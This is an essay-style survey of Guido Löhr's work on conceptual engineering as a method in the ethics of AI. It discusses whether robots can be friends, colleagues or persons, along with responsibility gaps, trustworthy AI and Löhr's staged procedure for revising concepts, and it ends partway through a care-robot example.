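# Guido Löhr on conceptual engineering as a method in the ethics of AI

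## How conceptual engineering entered the ethics of AI, up to 2022

Conceptual engineering is the practice of proposing which concepts people should use, rather than describing the concepts they already have. In the early 2020s several philosophers recommended it for the ethics of AI, hoping that it would help with questions such as whether a robot can be a person, a friend or a colleague. Guido Löhr's paper, which appeared online in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2023, asks exactly what method conceptual engineering is, if it is a new method in the ethics of AI. Löhr is an assistant professor of logic and AI at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and earlier worked in Eindhoven for the Dutch research programme Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies. He has doubts about the recommendation but is sympathetic to conceptual engineering, since he describes philosophy in general as "a kind of normative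 conceptual engineering".

### Three ways to ask whether a robot can be a friend

Somebody who asks "Can a robot be a friend?" may want to know what friendship really is and whether a machine could take part in it, which philosophers call a realist question. She may instead be doing conceptual analysis, asking whether competent speakers, given a full description of the robot, would call it a friend according to their current concept of friendship. Or she may already know how people use the word and be doing conceptual engineering, asking how they should use it now that social robots exist.

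Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, illustrate the same distinction with a philosopher who says that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. She could be making a claim about war, making a claim about the concept of war, or proposing a change to that concept. The difference shows only when somebody objects. "Nobody uses the word like that" is a serious objection if she is analysing the existing concept. It doesn't count against a proposal to change the concept, because she already knew it when she made the proposal, but she does have to explain why the new concept would be better.

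The debate uses two technical terms throughout. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is the set of criteria that determine which things those are. Philosophers of language often model the intension as a function that takes a possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been, and returns the word's extension in that world. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union changed the intension of "planet". Besides orbiting the sun and being round, a planet now has to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This removed Pluto from the extension, although Pluto itself had not changed. With robots, the intension mostly matters more than the extension. Perhaps no existing machine is a friend, but it is a further question whether a machine that somebody built in the future could meet the criteria.

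### Haslanger's definition of "woman"

The example that nearly everyone in this literature uses comes from feminist philosophy. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, begins with her own list of ways to take a question of the form "What is X?" A conceptual inquiry spells out the ordinary concept. A descriptive one looks at the things people apply the word to and tries to find the kind, natural or social, that they belong to. An analytical inquiry starts from the point of having the concept at all and looks for the concept that would serve that point best. (Her label is unlucky, since "analytical" here means nearly the opposite of conceptual analysis. Later writers usually say "ameliorative".)

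Haslanger wants a concept of gender useful for fighting injustice. It should help identify and explain persistent inequalities between females and males, while allowing for the differences that race and class make. So she proposes that someone is a woman if and only if her society systematically subordinates her along some dimension (economic, political, legal or social) and she is marked out for this treatment by some bodily feature, observed or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's biological role in reproduction. She defines "man" the same way, with privilege in place of subordination and the male role in place of the female one.

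Haslanger's concern is "how we might usefully revise what we mean", and for that purpose she thinks we should organise the category of women around oppression. Her definition would be hopeless as a report on ordinary English, because it implies that a female who had never been subordinated because of her sex would not be a woman. Haslanger accepts this implication, though she doubts that there are many such people, and she adds that feminism should work towards a day when there are no more women (there would still be females).

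An obvious objection to Haslanger is that she has changed the subject, so that someone who asks what a woman is gets an answer about something else. She replies that ordinary concepts are vague enough to stretch, and that a theorist may keep the old word if its central functions stay the same, for instance if it still helps explain the core phenomena people used it to pick out. She also sets a political condition, which depends on the goals and likely effects of taking over the word, and admits that this condition is hard to state in general terms. Much the same objection applies to machines, because a definition of "friend" loose enough to include a chatbot may no longer be about friendship.

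### What the engineer is trying to change

Haslanger wrote down a definition, but it is less clear what would have to happen next for her project to succeed. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of the target, where the target is what a conceptual engineer tries to change. Löhr reviews three theories of what the target is.

Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018) shaped the discussion. He takes conceptual engineering to aim at changing a word's intension and extension, which depend largely on things outside any speaker's head, such as what experts think, how people have used the word since its introduction, and what the world is like. He is therefore pessimistic about changing meanings deliberately. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, he argues that nobody can change a word's history and that much of it is unknowable. Its meaning also depends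 partly on patterns of use across billions of speech events that nobody directs. Even someone who knew all these facts would not know how they determine the word's meaning. On this view, an ethicist who wants "friend" to cover certain robots has little chance of succeeding. Despite this pessimism, the book did much to start the boom in conceptual engineering, and Cappelen says he has never seen interest in a philosophical topic grow so explosively.

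Koch and colleagues collect the replies to Cappelen. Steffen Koch thinks that groups have long-range control over meanings, because if enough people misuse a word in the same way for long enough, the misuse becomes the meaning. Jennifer Nado asks readers to imagine a god of semantics who reveals that "marriage" refers only to unions of a man and a woman, and always will, however people use the word. She thinks campaigners for same-sex marriage would still try to persuade people to classify same-sex and opposite-sex couples together. That seems right, and it counts more against Cappelen's assumption that conceptual engineering aims to change meanings than against his pessimism about whether we can change them. If the campaigners could get everything they wanted without changing the meaning of "marriage", then changing it was not their goal.

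Mark Pinder's theory requires much less. It aims to change speaker meaning, which is what a person intends to convey with a word on a particular occasion. Suppose a football pundit announces that she will use "statisticians" for people who never play but watch every match and know all the numbers, and then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians. If her audience understands her, she has succeeded. An ethicist can likewise define "friend" to include some robots for the length of an article, though this may not change how anyone treats robots afterwards. Pinder thinks that most of the famous projects, including Haslanger's, make sense as local definitions of this kind. Sigurd Jorem, who also works with speaker meaning, doubts that changing it is enough for the more ambitious projects.

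Edouard Machery, Joey Pollock and Manuel Gustavo Isaac treat the concepts to be engineered as something in people's minds. Many psychologists use "concept" for a body of information that people retrieve by default when they categorize things or draw inferences. (Pollock speaks of a concept's inferential role, which is a similar idea.) For many people, the word "friend" presumably brings to mind another human being and some shared history. A conceptual engineer can add or remove information, or change which parts come to mind automatically, by ordinary means such as evidence and teaching. Machery counts it as an advantage that this approach doesn't require settling what constitutes the meaning of a word, which philosophers show no sign of agreeing on.

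These theories may not all be rivals, since Koch and colleagues leave open whether "conceptual engineering" covers several different activities, each with its own target. Löhr's objection still applies to all three: they explain when an ethicist should apply a word, but too little of what follows once she has applied it.

### Responsibility

Philosophers of AI had two motives for taking up conceptual engineering while the method was still unsettled. One was impatience. Löhr observes that questions about the essence of personhood or the nature of sentience look as intractable as ever, while society will soon answer the practical versions of them with or without philosophers. The other was that existing concepts may not fit new technologies. Hopster and Löhr (2023) argue in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* that emerging technologies put pressure on conceptual systems and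 can cause "conceptual disruption". If a concept took shape before any machine could hold a conversation, present usage may not settle whether it applies to machines that can, in which case analysing that usage will not answer the question. Herman Veluwenkamp and Jeroen van den Hoven came to the method from engineering. In *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (2023), they apply to concepts the techniques of Value Sensitive Design, a procedure for building the values of affected people into a technology.

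The most fully worked-out example from 2022 concerns the responsibility gap. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians. Its makers tested it diligently, and nobody intended the deaths or could have foreseen them. The weapon cannot be responsible because it is not a moral agent. Responsibility also requires control, and the weapon acted too independently for any human to control it. So it seems that nobody is responsible, which is hard to accept when people built the weapon, deployed it and stood to gain from it.

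In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) arrange the published positions on responsibility gaps in a flowchart, without taking a position on whether such gaps exist. They point out that every route to an answer passes through a question about the content of a concept, such as whether responsibility requires control or only some weaker relation, or how much influence counts as control. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow require a strong form of control and therefore conclude that there is a gap. Sven Nyholm compares the operator of an AI system to a parent supervising a small child, and finds no gap because he holds that such supervision is enough. Himmelreich and Köhler conclude that the parties should argue about which conception of responsibility people ought to have. To make that question tractable, they list six things people use the concept for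 and ask whether Nyholm's undemanding conception would serve each as well as the strict one.

| Function of "responsibility" | What people do with it | Why supervision might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Keep a moral record of someone's conduct | People already judge one another for habits and omissions that they do not strictly control |
| Answerability | Settle who owes an explanation | Parents answer for what their small children do |
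| Communication and education | Teach and affirm moral norms | The operator can pass the lesson on by retraining the system |
| Desert | Settle who deserves blame, praise or punishment | An adult who starts a bank robbery deserves blame when a child accomplice badly hurts a bystander |
| Incentive | Give people reasons to behave well | The operator is in the best position to change what the system does |
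| Compensation | Settle who pays for damage | Someone may have to pay without fault or control, as under strict liability |

Most of this is plausible, but the desert row is weak, and people worried about scapegoats will care about it most. The adult in the example sets out to rob a bank. In Himmelreich and Köhler's other case, a person presses a button on a machine that has a small chance of killing someone and no other use. Both do something plainly wrong at the outset. The operator in a responsibility gap, as Himmelreich and Köhler describe it, has been careful and could not have foreseen the harm, so it does not follow that the operator deserves blame as well.

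Himmelreich and Köhler's second defence is that philosophers might have to revise the concept of desert too. They call their approach "infectious" because the functions of one concept lead to related concepts, which then come up for revision as well. This is candid, but it makes the job much bigger. It also becomes hard to say what would count against a proposal if an engineer may revise any concept that conflicts with it. They present the exercise as an illustration and do not claim to have solved the problem. Others have since gone further in the same direction, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp 2025) applies the method to the concept of a responsibility gap itself.

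### Trust

The second case was discussed in Delft on 25 November 2022, at a workshop that the Delft Digital Ethics Centre ran with the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, where Köhler works. The programme, *Conceptual Engineering and AI* (2022), lists Juri Viehoff's "Making Trust Safe for Robots?" as the first talk of the day and Löhr's "Conceptual Engineering and AI: Metaphysics and Constraints" in the afternoon. Viehoff's article came out the following year, with "AI" instead of "Robots" in its title.

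Most philosophers of trust think people are speaking loosely when they say they trust Google Maps or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to do the corners. They define trust as reliance plus something that only makes sense towards an agent, such as an expectation of goodwill or a belief that the other party has made a commitment. This would explain why a person feels betrayed when a friend lets her down but merely annoyed when the bus does. It would also make "trustworthy AI" a mistake. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, reports that several AI ethicists reject the phrase for this reason, with support from decades of conceptual analysis. Nguyen, however, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that consists in no longer asking whether a thing will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope has put its reliability out of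 her mind, and people can trust online calendars in the same way.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats this as a choice between two concepts of trust, the agent-centred one and Nguyen's. Viehoff sets four requirements for a good concept. It should separate trust from mere reliance, help to explain how people cooperate, make sense of the feelings that follow when trust fails, and account for distrust. In an old story, the people of Königsberg relied on Kant's punctual walks. On the agent-centred view they did not trust him, since he had promised them nothing, but on Nguyen's view they trusted him from the moment they stopped checking. Somebody planning a day could use the agent-centred concept to identify whom she might motivate by showing trust, and Nguyen's to identify where she is no longer on her guard. Viehoff thinks that it does not matter which concept prevails, so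 long as everyone knows which one is in use.

Critics such as Mark Ryan and Pepijn Al fear that the public will apply "trust" to AI systems while keeping the warm expectations that belong to trust between people, and that companies will evade their responsibilities as a result. Viehoff replies that if nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either, and a wary person can only decline to rely on it. When large firms deploy systems that users can hardly understand and often cannot avoid, Viehoff would rather those users were able to distrust the systems, with the anger and suspicion that distrust involves.

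Whether this outweighs the critics' fear depends on how people behave when they hear the word, as Viehoff partly concedes. The evidence in the article is limited and mixed. Viehoff cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who judged AI agents in terms of trust were no more inclined to hold them fully morally responsible. This is relevant to confusion about who is to blame, but only indirectly to whether a label such as "trustworthy" makes customers careless. In a footnote, Viehoff mentions a study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues in which laypeople seemed more ready to trust an untrustworthy AI adviser than an untrustworthy human one.

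## The 2023 argument that redefining a word is not enough

Viehoff's dispute with the critics of "trustworthy AI" was ultimately about what people do once they have called a machine trustworthy. Löhr argues more generally that an ethicist of AI who proposes a new definition of "friend" or "person" must also explain what follows from using the word. A definition explains only when to use it, which he considers at most half the job, though he allows that this may be enough in other fields.

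The argument in the third section of his paper runs roughly like this:

1. The extension of a word is neither good nor bad in itself, and neither is its intension. If nothing followed from being a person, it would not matter whether "person" covered robots.
2. People have a reason to care whether a word applies because of what they may infer, expect or demand once it does.
3. So nobody can assess a proposed set of application conditions without knowing the consequences of application that go with it.
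4. When a proposal extends a word to robots, the old consequences often make no sense for them, so nobody can take those consequences for granted.
5. Therefore a proposal in the ethics of AI has to cover the consequences of application as well as the application conditions.

The fourth step is necessary because a philosopher could otherwise satisfy the first three by noting what already follows from a word and changing none of it.

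### The "bad rationale" objection

The first three steps go back to earlier joint work. Jorem and Löhr (2022), in *Inferentialist conceptual engineering*, start from an objection by Max Deutsch. He argues that the word "woman" refers to women, so it is already a good tool for talking about women, and that the same goes for "knowledge" and "free action". If the purpose of a word is to refer to something and it does so, Deutsch sees no defect to fix, and he concludes that conceptual engineering has what he calls a bad rationale.

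Jorem and Löhr think this is right about extensions. When a calf is born, the set of cows grows, but the meaning of "cow" does not improve. Atheists believe that the concept of God has an empty extension, but they don't object to the concept, which they need in order to deny that God exists. There is also nothing wrong with the set of all cows and electrons, though nobody needs a short word for it.

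Defects in intensions are not a much better explanation of why people redefine words. The only defect Jorem and Löhr can think of is vagueness, where an intension fails to determine a definite extension. (Strictly speaking, an intension is a function from possible worlds to extensions and cannot fail in this way, but they set this aside.) Removing vagueness might explain why astronomers redefined "planet". It doesn't explain Haslanger's project or the campaign for same-sex marriage, since neither set out to make a vague word precise. Many vague words, such as "bald" and "sandwich", don't need to be made precise. Whether vagueness is a problem seems to depend on what people use the word for.

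Deutsch concludes that conceptual engineering is pointless, but Jorem and Löhr conclude that philosophers have misdescribed what the engineer changes. They propose that she changes a word's inferential role, which consists of the inferences that lead people to apply the word and those they may draw afterwards. Someone who says that there is a shark in the bay may have seen a fin, and her listeners may infer that there is an animal in the bay and that they should not go swimming. If the speaker says "duck" instead, they may still infer that there is an animal, but the fin no longer supports her statement and they have no reason to stay out of the water. Inferentialists such as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold that meaning fundamentally consists of such roles. Jorem and Löhr don't commit themselves to that view. They claim only that inferences are worth changing, whatever meanings turn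 out to be.

On this account, a conceptual engineer can start with either the criteria for applying a concept or the consequences of applying it. For example, a proposed diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia nearly exempted the far-right terrorist Anders Behring Breivik from punishment. If the diagnosis has that consequence, its criteria should pick out people whom it would be wrong to punish. The legal consequence may have to change instead if the criteria are fine as they are.

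Jorem and Löhr also use an example from the British version of the Swedish television series *Real Humans*. Joe, a married man, has sex with Anita, the family's service robot, which he takes to be a machine without feelings. (Anita is conscious, but nobody knows this yet.) Joe thinks of it as masturbation with a sex toy. His wife, Laura, considers it adultery and asks him to move out for a while. They disagree about whether to call it "cheating" largely because the word entitles Laura to blame Joe and gives her a reason to leave him. Jorem and Löhr point out that our present concept of cheating might cover what Joe did even if he does not deserve those consequences. In that case, examining the present concept more closely would not resolve the quarrel, and Joe and Laura would need a different concept.

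### Friends, colleagues and persons

In the 2023 paper, Löhr applies this to three words. Suppose an ethicist argues that some robots have everything people really value in a friend, and that only prejudice in favour of humans keeps the word from applying to them. She widens the definition of "friend" to include these robots. People owe their friends loyalty, so the new definition raises the question of whether they owe it to the robots too. Löhr remarks that nobody can claim to be the friend of something she would sell as soon as the new model came out. Similarly, if a robot can be a colleague, there is a question of whether the firm should consider it for promotion along with everyone else. He finds it hard even to make sense of owing a robot loyalty or considering it for promotion unless the robot could be loyal or benefit from a promotion.

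"Person" is the hardest of the three. Nobody may buy or sell a person, so a manufacturer could no longer sell a robot that counted as one. The robot might also have the right to refuse to work, to start a family and to apply for a passport. Löhr calls such consequences "completely absurd" for all the robots known when he was writing.

This puts anyone who wants to extend the word in a dilemma. If she keeps the consequences of being a person, she has to accept that robots should get passports. If she drops them, being a person no longer guarantees having rights, and Löhr thinks this would seriously erode one of our most fundamental moral concepts. The concept might then no longer serve the purpose that made people care about it.

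The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Löhr's examples are not all absurd in the same way. It is hard to say what it would mean for a present-day robot to start a family, but a parliament could ban the sale of certain robots, and manufacturers would understand the ban. Such a ban might be a bad idea, but showing that would take an ethical argument about what the robots are like and who would gain or lose. So the ethicist may be able to keep some of the old consequences while dropping others, though she would still have to go through them and say which, as Löhr demands.

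Person, friend and colleague are the paper's only real cases. Löhr gives no worked revision of responsibility, agency or trust, the concepts that cause much of the trouble in the ethics of AI, but his distinction is easy to apply to them. For example (the example is not Löhr's), the conditions for being responsible for a harm plausibly include control over what caused it and some knowledge of what might happen. The consequences include blame and a duty to compensate the victims. When a careful operator of an autonomous weapon lacks control, there seems to be a responsibility gap. An ethicist could close the gap by relaxing the control condition so that supervising the weapon is enough. If all the consequences stay the same, the operator now deserves blame and also has to pay, although she did nothing careless. An ethicist who only wanted somebody to compensate the victims would therefore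 also have to separate compensation from blame.

Himmelreich and Köhler did much of this work in 2022, because their six functions of responsibility are largely things people do after calling someone responsible. Löhr's complaint applies better to philosophers who offer only a definition.

### Entitlements and commitments

Löhr calls the alternative pragmatist, after a tradition that treats words as tools for acting in the world and doubts that they merely represent it. As he summarises such accounts, conceptual engineers try to change normative relations between people. These relations determine what a speaker is entitled to apply a word to, and what she and her listeners are then entitled or committed to infer and do.

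In Löhr's everyday example, someone tells you that her cat is pregnant. You may then infer that she has a pet and that it is expecting kittens, and you may ask what she will do with them, or perhaps whether you can have one. She can't very well go on to say that she has a cat but no pet. Her remark has slightly changed what each of you may say and ask. Löhr compares this with a red traffic light, which does not physically stop anyone from crossing the street, although other people may criticise those who cross and the police may fine them. He thinks language is a large part of the same system of norms.

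The political example is marriage in Mexico, where same-sex marriage became legal nationwide in 2022. The change committed the authorities to applying the official concept of marriage to same-sex couples under certain conditions, which allowed many couples to marry who could not do so before. Löhr regards such a legal change as a conceptual change.

The 2023 paper rejects representationalist accounts only for the ethics of AI, but Löhr and Jorem had already objected to them in 2022 as accounts of conceptual engineering as a whole. Löhr returns to the whole field in *What is pragmatist conceptual engineering?*, a 2025 article in the journal *Inquiry*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, conceptual engineers already share the pragmatist assumption that concepts can be better or worse relative to our goals, but they rarely engage with pragmatist authors,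 and representationalist theories of concepts have dominated their debate. Löhr holds that many of the problems they discuss arise from this. Cappelen's pessimism about controlling meanings seems to be one of them, since Mexico changed who could marry without anyone first having to work out what determines the meaning of "marriage".

### Can the consequences simply stay as they are?

The Mexican case is also slightly awkward for Löhr, because the campaigners wanted to change who qualified for marriage while keeping the rights and duties that came with it. Jorem and Löhr themselves say that in the paradigm case an engineer changes when a word applies and generally keeps its consequences intact.

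A representationalist can use this to reply that extensions matter a great deal once the consequences are fixed, even though they are neither good nor bad in themselves. The shape of a key is also neither good nor bad in itself, but it doesn't follow that locksmiths are wasting their time or really making something other than keys. Likewise, a conceptual engineer could still be changing extensions for the sake of what depends on them.

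This reply mostly works against the 2022 argument, and Jorem and Löhr come close to granting it. They consider Jennifer Nado's view that an engineer devises a procedure for classifying things to fill a practical role, such as identifying the couples who have certain rights. On that view, the rights belong to what people do with the concept of marriage and need not be part of its content. In an answer they call "partly concessive", Jorem and Löhr say that an engineer has to pay attention to the consequences wherever they come from. They still prefer to count the consequences as part of what she engineers, since these can need revision too, and a single account can then cover changes to both the classification and its consequences. That is a reason of theoretical economy, which a representationalist could forgo.

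Löhr gave a better answer in 2023, arguing that an ethicist who proposes only application conditions has tacitly decided that the consequences should stay the same. His example is Sven Nyholm's discussion of whether robots can be colleagues, a question Löhr took up again in a longer case study in 2025. Nyholm borrows his conditions from Monika Betzler and Jörg Löschke. Colleagues work at a similar level of the hierarchy, so a general and a low-ranking soldier are not obviously colleagues. They also do similar tasks, or different tasks towards the same goal, and can judge each other's successes and failures better than friends and family can. Nyholm finds that existing robots don't meet these conditions and concludes that they cannot be colleagues. Löhr reads this as unacknowledged conceptual engineering, because Nyholm assumes without argument that what follows from being a colleague should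 stay as it is, and so that the present use of the word is ethically the best one.

This reading is a little harsh on Nyholm. If he only meant to report what "colleague" means now, he doesn't need to defend the present concept, and only someone who uses his report to decide how to treat robots makes the assumption. His conclusion is also negative, so he doesn't face the puzzle about promotion. It would arise for an opponent who used the same conditions and found a robot that met them.

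Still, Löhr's answer to the representationalist is that she can add a sentence to her proposal stating that all the consequences remain the same. That sentence is easy to defend for same-sex marriage, and it is what the campaigners were asking for. For a robot colleague, she would have to check it against each thing that colleagues may expect of one another and of their employer, and some of these expectations would not hold for the robot. Doing this work matters much more than whether she calls it engineering.

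### Taking personhood apart

The second half of the dilemma was that a concept of person with different consequences might lose its function. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give some reason to doubt this, although they do not cite Löhr. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve practical problems. In their view, a society can confer these rights and responsibilities separately. They base this on Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, where someone may have the right to use land without the right to sell it.

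Some of their precedents have little to do with robots. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a case against the ship itself, which is useful when the owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies. If no owner comes forward to pay the claim, the court can order the ship sold. New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people and contains no claim that it is conscious.

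For autonomous AI agents, Leibo and colleagues sketch a "Chartered Autonomous Entity". It would have rights to perpetuity, property and contract. In return, it would have duties to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. A temporary version would lose the right to perpetuity and gain a duty to delete itself under specified conditions.

The ship is a good counterexample to the idea that personhood is all or nothing, because the law treats it as a person for one purpose and a court can still sell it. But Löhr was worried about a moral concept, and a ship is at most a legal person. If people keep moral and legal personhood apart, courts can go on arresting ships without making anyone think less of human beings. Leibo and colleagues want to weaken this separation. They see both as statuses that a community confers, moral personhood through tacit norms and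 legal personhood through explicit rules. That makes it harder to be confident that changing one will not affect the other.

They themselves write that widening the category of persons could dilute the unique status of human beings, and they see a large risk that such shifts would degrade the value of human personhood. Yet in their conclusion they say that the flexibility of the bundle is "precisely what prevents its misuse", which is hard to reconcile with that warning. The precedents don't settle the matter, because ships and rivers do not hold conversations or compete with people for the standing of a person. Löhr says only that the concept might lose its function, and he offers no evidence about how likely that is.

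By Löhr's own test, the proposal has a gap. Leibo and colleagues spell out the consequences of being a chartered entity, but they refuse on principle to list criteria that an AI must meet to count as a person. This is mostly the reverse of the problem Löhr finds in the philosophers he criticises, who gave conditions without consequences. Leibo and colleagues do say that the charter might suit goal-driven autonomous agents, and that the need is most pressing where nobody can identify an owner, but a court would want to know much more before granting a charter.

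In *Robot rights in joint action* (2022), Löhr himself argues that we have reason to ascribe certain entitlements, one part of the bundle, even to non-sentient robots, provided that we collaborate with them. A robot could have such an entitlement without anyone calling it a person. This suggests a way around the dilemma. Ethicists could argue about particular entitlements one at a time and leave the word "person" alone. That might settle most of the practical questions that led people to ask whether a robot can be a person, though it would not answer that question itself.

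## Löhr's procedure for revising a concept, and its 2025 reworking

Whether ethicists revise the whole concept of a person or only one entitlement at a time, someone has to draft the change, evaluate it and persuade others to adopt it. Löhr complains that philosophers usually call all three tasks "conceptual engineering". David Chalmers, for instance, defines it as the design, evaluation and implementation of concepts, as de Donato-Rodríguez notes in *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (2025).

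Löhr uses "conceptual engineering" only for drafting proposals to introduce, revise or eliminate a concept. He calls assessing those proposals "conceptual ethics", and the reasons considered can be prudential and epistemic as well as moral. "Conceptual activism" is trying to get people to adopt or keep a concept. The same person may do all three, but distinguishing them helps identify which one a critic is attacking. For example, the objection that Haslanger's definition of "woman" will never catch on is an objection to campaigning for it, but the definition could still be the right one for feminist theorists to use.

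### Four steps

| Step | Who acts | What they need to know | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Conceptual ethicist | The interests, values and moral principles of the people affected; what the present concepts do and how they relate to one another | Constraints on a solution |
| Design | Conceptual engineer | The constraints and the available empirical evidence | Proposals, each with application conditions, consequences of application and a risk assessment |
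| Judgement | Conceptual ethicist | How well each proposal would work, and the likely effects and risks of introducing it | A decision on whether, when and how to seek adoption |
| Adoption | Conceptual activist | How to reach people and use influence | Reports of problems, which go back to the ethicist |

Löhr wants the ethicist to start with the conceptual scheme, the whole network of concepts that people use, before there is any proposal to assess. She looks for places where a new technology has caused trouble and sets constraints that the engineer's solution must meet. For example, she may ask for a concept as close as possible to present usage, or for one that matches real divisions in nature.

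Suppose an ethicist asks for a concept of friendship that can deal with chatbots. The engineer has to state when a chatbot would count as a friend. For the reasons Löhr gave against mere redefinition, the engineer also has to state what users and chatbots could then expect of each other. Löhr also wants a forecast of further disruption and of "unforeseeable inferential consequences", by which he presumably means consequences that are hard to foresee. For example, if a chatbot can be a friend, people may start to wonder whether a company wrongs its customers when it shuts down an old model. Ideally, several experts would draft rival proposals for the ethicist to choose between.

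The ethicist then decides whether a proposal meets her constraints and whether anyone should try to put it into practice. A better concept may not be worth introducing if people strongly resist it or if the change would cause too much disruption. Löhr thinks this judgement takes a lot of empirical knowledge, and ideally some modelling and a team of researchers. If the ethicist approves, the activist makes the case through podcasts, television, books or films. To do this, she needs the public's trust and either money or influence. If the new concept of friendship causes much social disruption, the activist tells the ethicist, who sends the engineer back to work.

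Löhr offers this only as a framework to start from, and his 2023 paper contains no case that goes through all four steps.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Löhr names three faults that the ethicist might find. A gap occurs when people have no concept that fits something new, such as an AI system unlike anything they have met before. An overlap occurs when more than one concept seems to fit and people don't know which to use. A misalignment occurs when the way people use a concept conflicts with their values or goals.

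Löhr's example of an overlap is a sophisticated chatbot, since "person" and "object" both seem to fit it more or less. He then writes that this generates a gap, which requires a new concept. But that doesn't follow, because if both concepts fit, people could choose one, and they would need a new concept only if neither choice were acceptable. Perhaps this is what he has in mind, since calling the chatbot a person has absurd consequences and calling it an object may leave out something important about it. The difference matters because the ethicist would request a way of choosing between the two concepts for an overlap, but a new concept for a gap.

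Hopster and Löhr describe an overlap more clearly in their October 2023 article, using the example of love between humans and robots. On David Levy's behaviourist view, a robot genuinely loves if it speaks and acts just as a human lover would. Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank think that what goes on inside the robot, such as its emotions and intentions, also matters, and they found that the robots of the time did not qualify. The choice between these views could affect whether someone can register a partnership with a robot or commit adultery with one. Robot manufacturers will probably favour the behaviourist view, since it would allow them to sell real love.

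Hopster and Löhr take their example of misalignment from a dispute about large language models. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It warned of "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. A group of AI ethicists replied, in a statement published by the research institute DAIR, that such language wrongly attributes agency to artefacts, when the people who build them are accountable. Hopster and Löhr interpret this reply as an allegation of misalignment, because calling a language model an agent makes it easier for its developers to shift responsibility on to it.

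The ethicist who makes this diagnosis may have taken a side on a contested question before the engineer has designed anything. Someone who thinks that a system can be an agent while its developers remain fully accountable will see no misalignment in calling it an agent.

### Reflective equilibrium as the test of success

Löhr tests a proposal by asking whether adopting it would produce a reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their judgements, principles and background theories until they all fit together. An ethicist working on friendship might start with the judgements that people owe their friends loyalty and that a certain man's chatbot is his friend. If the man would happily replace the chatbot with a newer model, she would have to revise her views. She could decide that the chatbot is not a friend, weaken the principle about loyalty, or distinguish two kinds of friendship.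 She would then have to check the result against everything else she accepts.

Löhr takes his definition of reflective equilibrium from the philosopher Georg Brun. In *Re-engineering contested concepts*, Brun (2022) points out that if consistency were the only test, a theorist could pick any theory she liked and accept whatever followed from it. She must therefore be able to explain why she gave up any of her initial judgements, so that she does not change the subject. Her theory should also have virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power, or practical applicability if it is about what people should do.

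This still allows more than one equilibrium. Löhr notes that a utilitarian might count a robot as a friend only if doing so was best for overall well-being, while a Kantian might look for reason and autonomy whatever the outcome. If a care robot comforts a patient but cannot reason, the utilitarian may want to call it a friend and the Kantian will refuse, although each has a coherent set of views. Löhr expects people with different values to reach different conclusions, and he thinks this probably explains why their disagreements look like deep metaphysical ones.

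He does not say whose values should set the constraints. Brun describes the process for a single agent, which may be a group, and sets aside how the members of a group would reach common judgements. Reaching them is most of the difficulty when a whole society has to share the concept.

### Keeping concepts in working order

Conceptual engineers usually describe their aim as amelioration, or making concepts better. Hopster and Löhr argue that philosophers who respond to new technology mostly try instead to keep a set of concepts functional when circumstances change. They call this aim adaptation.

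Their historical example is brain death. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep some patients with no significant brain activity breathing indefinitely. Doctors and families did not know whether to regard these patients as alive or dead, and so did not know whether surgeons could take their organs or whether removing the ventilator would be killing. The new concept of brain death, together with ethical codes for applying it, resolved the uncertainty. This made the medical scheme better than it had been during the confusion, but not obviously better than before the ventilator, when nobody needed such a concept. Adaptation can also consist in leaving a concept alone, as when Nyholm and Frank defend a concept of love that requires the right intentions.

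Hopster and Löhr chose their cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common adaptation is. They also admit that repairing a conceptual scheme is a kind of improvement. The distinction between adaptation and improvement is still useful for Löhr's procedure because it affects the constraints. An ethicist who aims at adaptation will ask the engineer to restore what a concept used to do, and may forget to ask whether that was worth doing. Restoring the old function of "woman", for example, would not have served Haslanger's aims.

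### Can a care robot be a colleague?

Löhr and Herman Veluwenkamp reworked the procedure in *Rethinking Philosophical Methodology*, a 2025 article in *Metaphilosophy*. Their steps come from Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman first proposed for technologies in the 1990s. Löhr had already recommended this approach at the end of his 2023 paper. He wanted sociologists or experimental philosophers to find out what the people affected value, and philosophers to make terms such as "privacy" precise enough to use. The framework is neutral about what concepts are and what a conceptual engineer changes, so a philosopher could follow it without accepting Löhr's pragmatism.

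The example is whether chatbots and humanoid robots that provide emotional support or help to care for patients and elderly people could be colleagues. Nyholm had asked about robot colleagues by starting from a philosophical definition, whereas Löhr and Veluwenkamp start from the people affected. De Donato-Rodríguez summarises the phases roughly like this:

1. **Stakeholders.** Researchers study how people use "colleague" and how it relates to other concepts. They identify the people whom the question affects, directly or indirectly, and what those people value. They might value a machine that protects people from harm, for example, or one that responds to their emotions.
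2. **Values and norms.** The researchers make these values more specific and translate them into norms, which is partly conceptual work.
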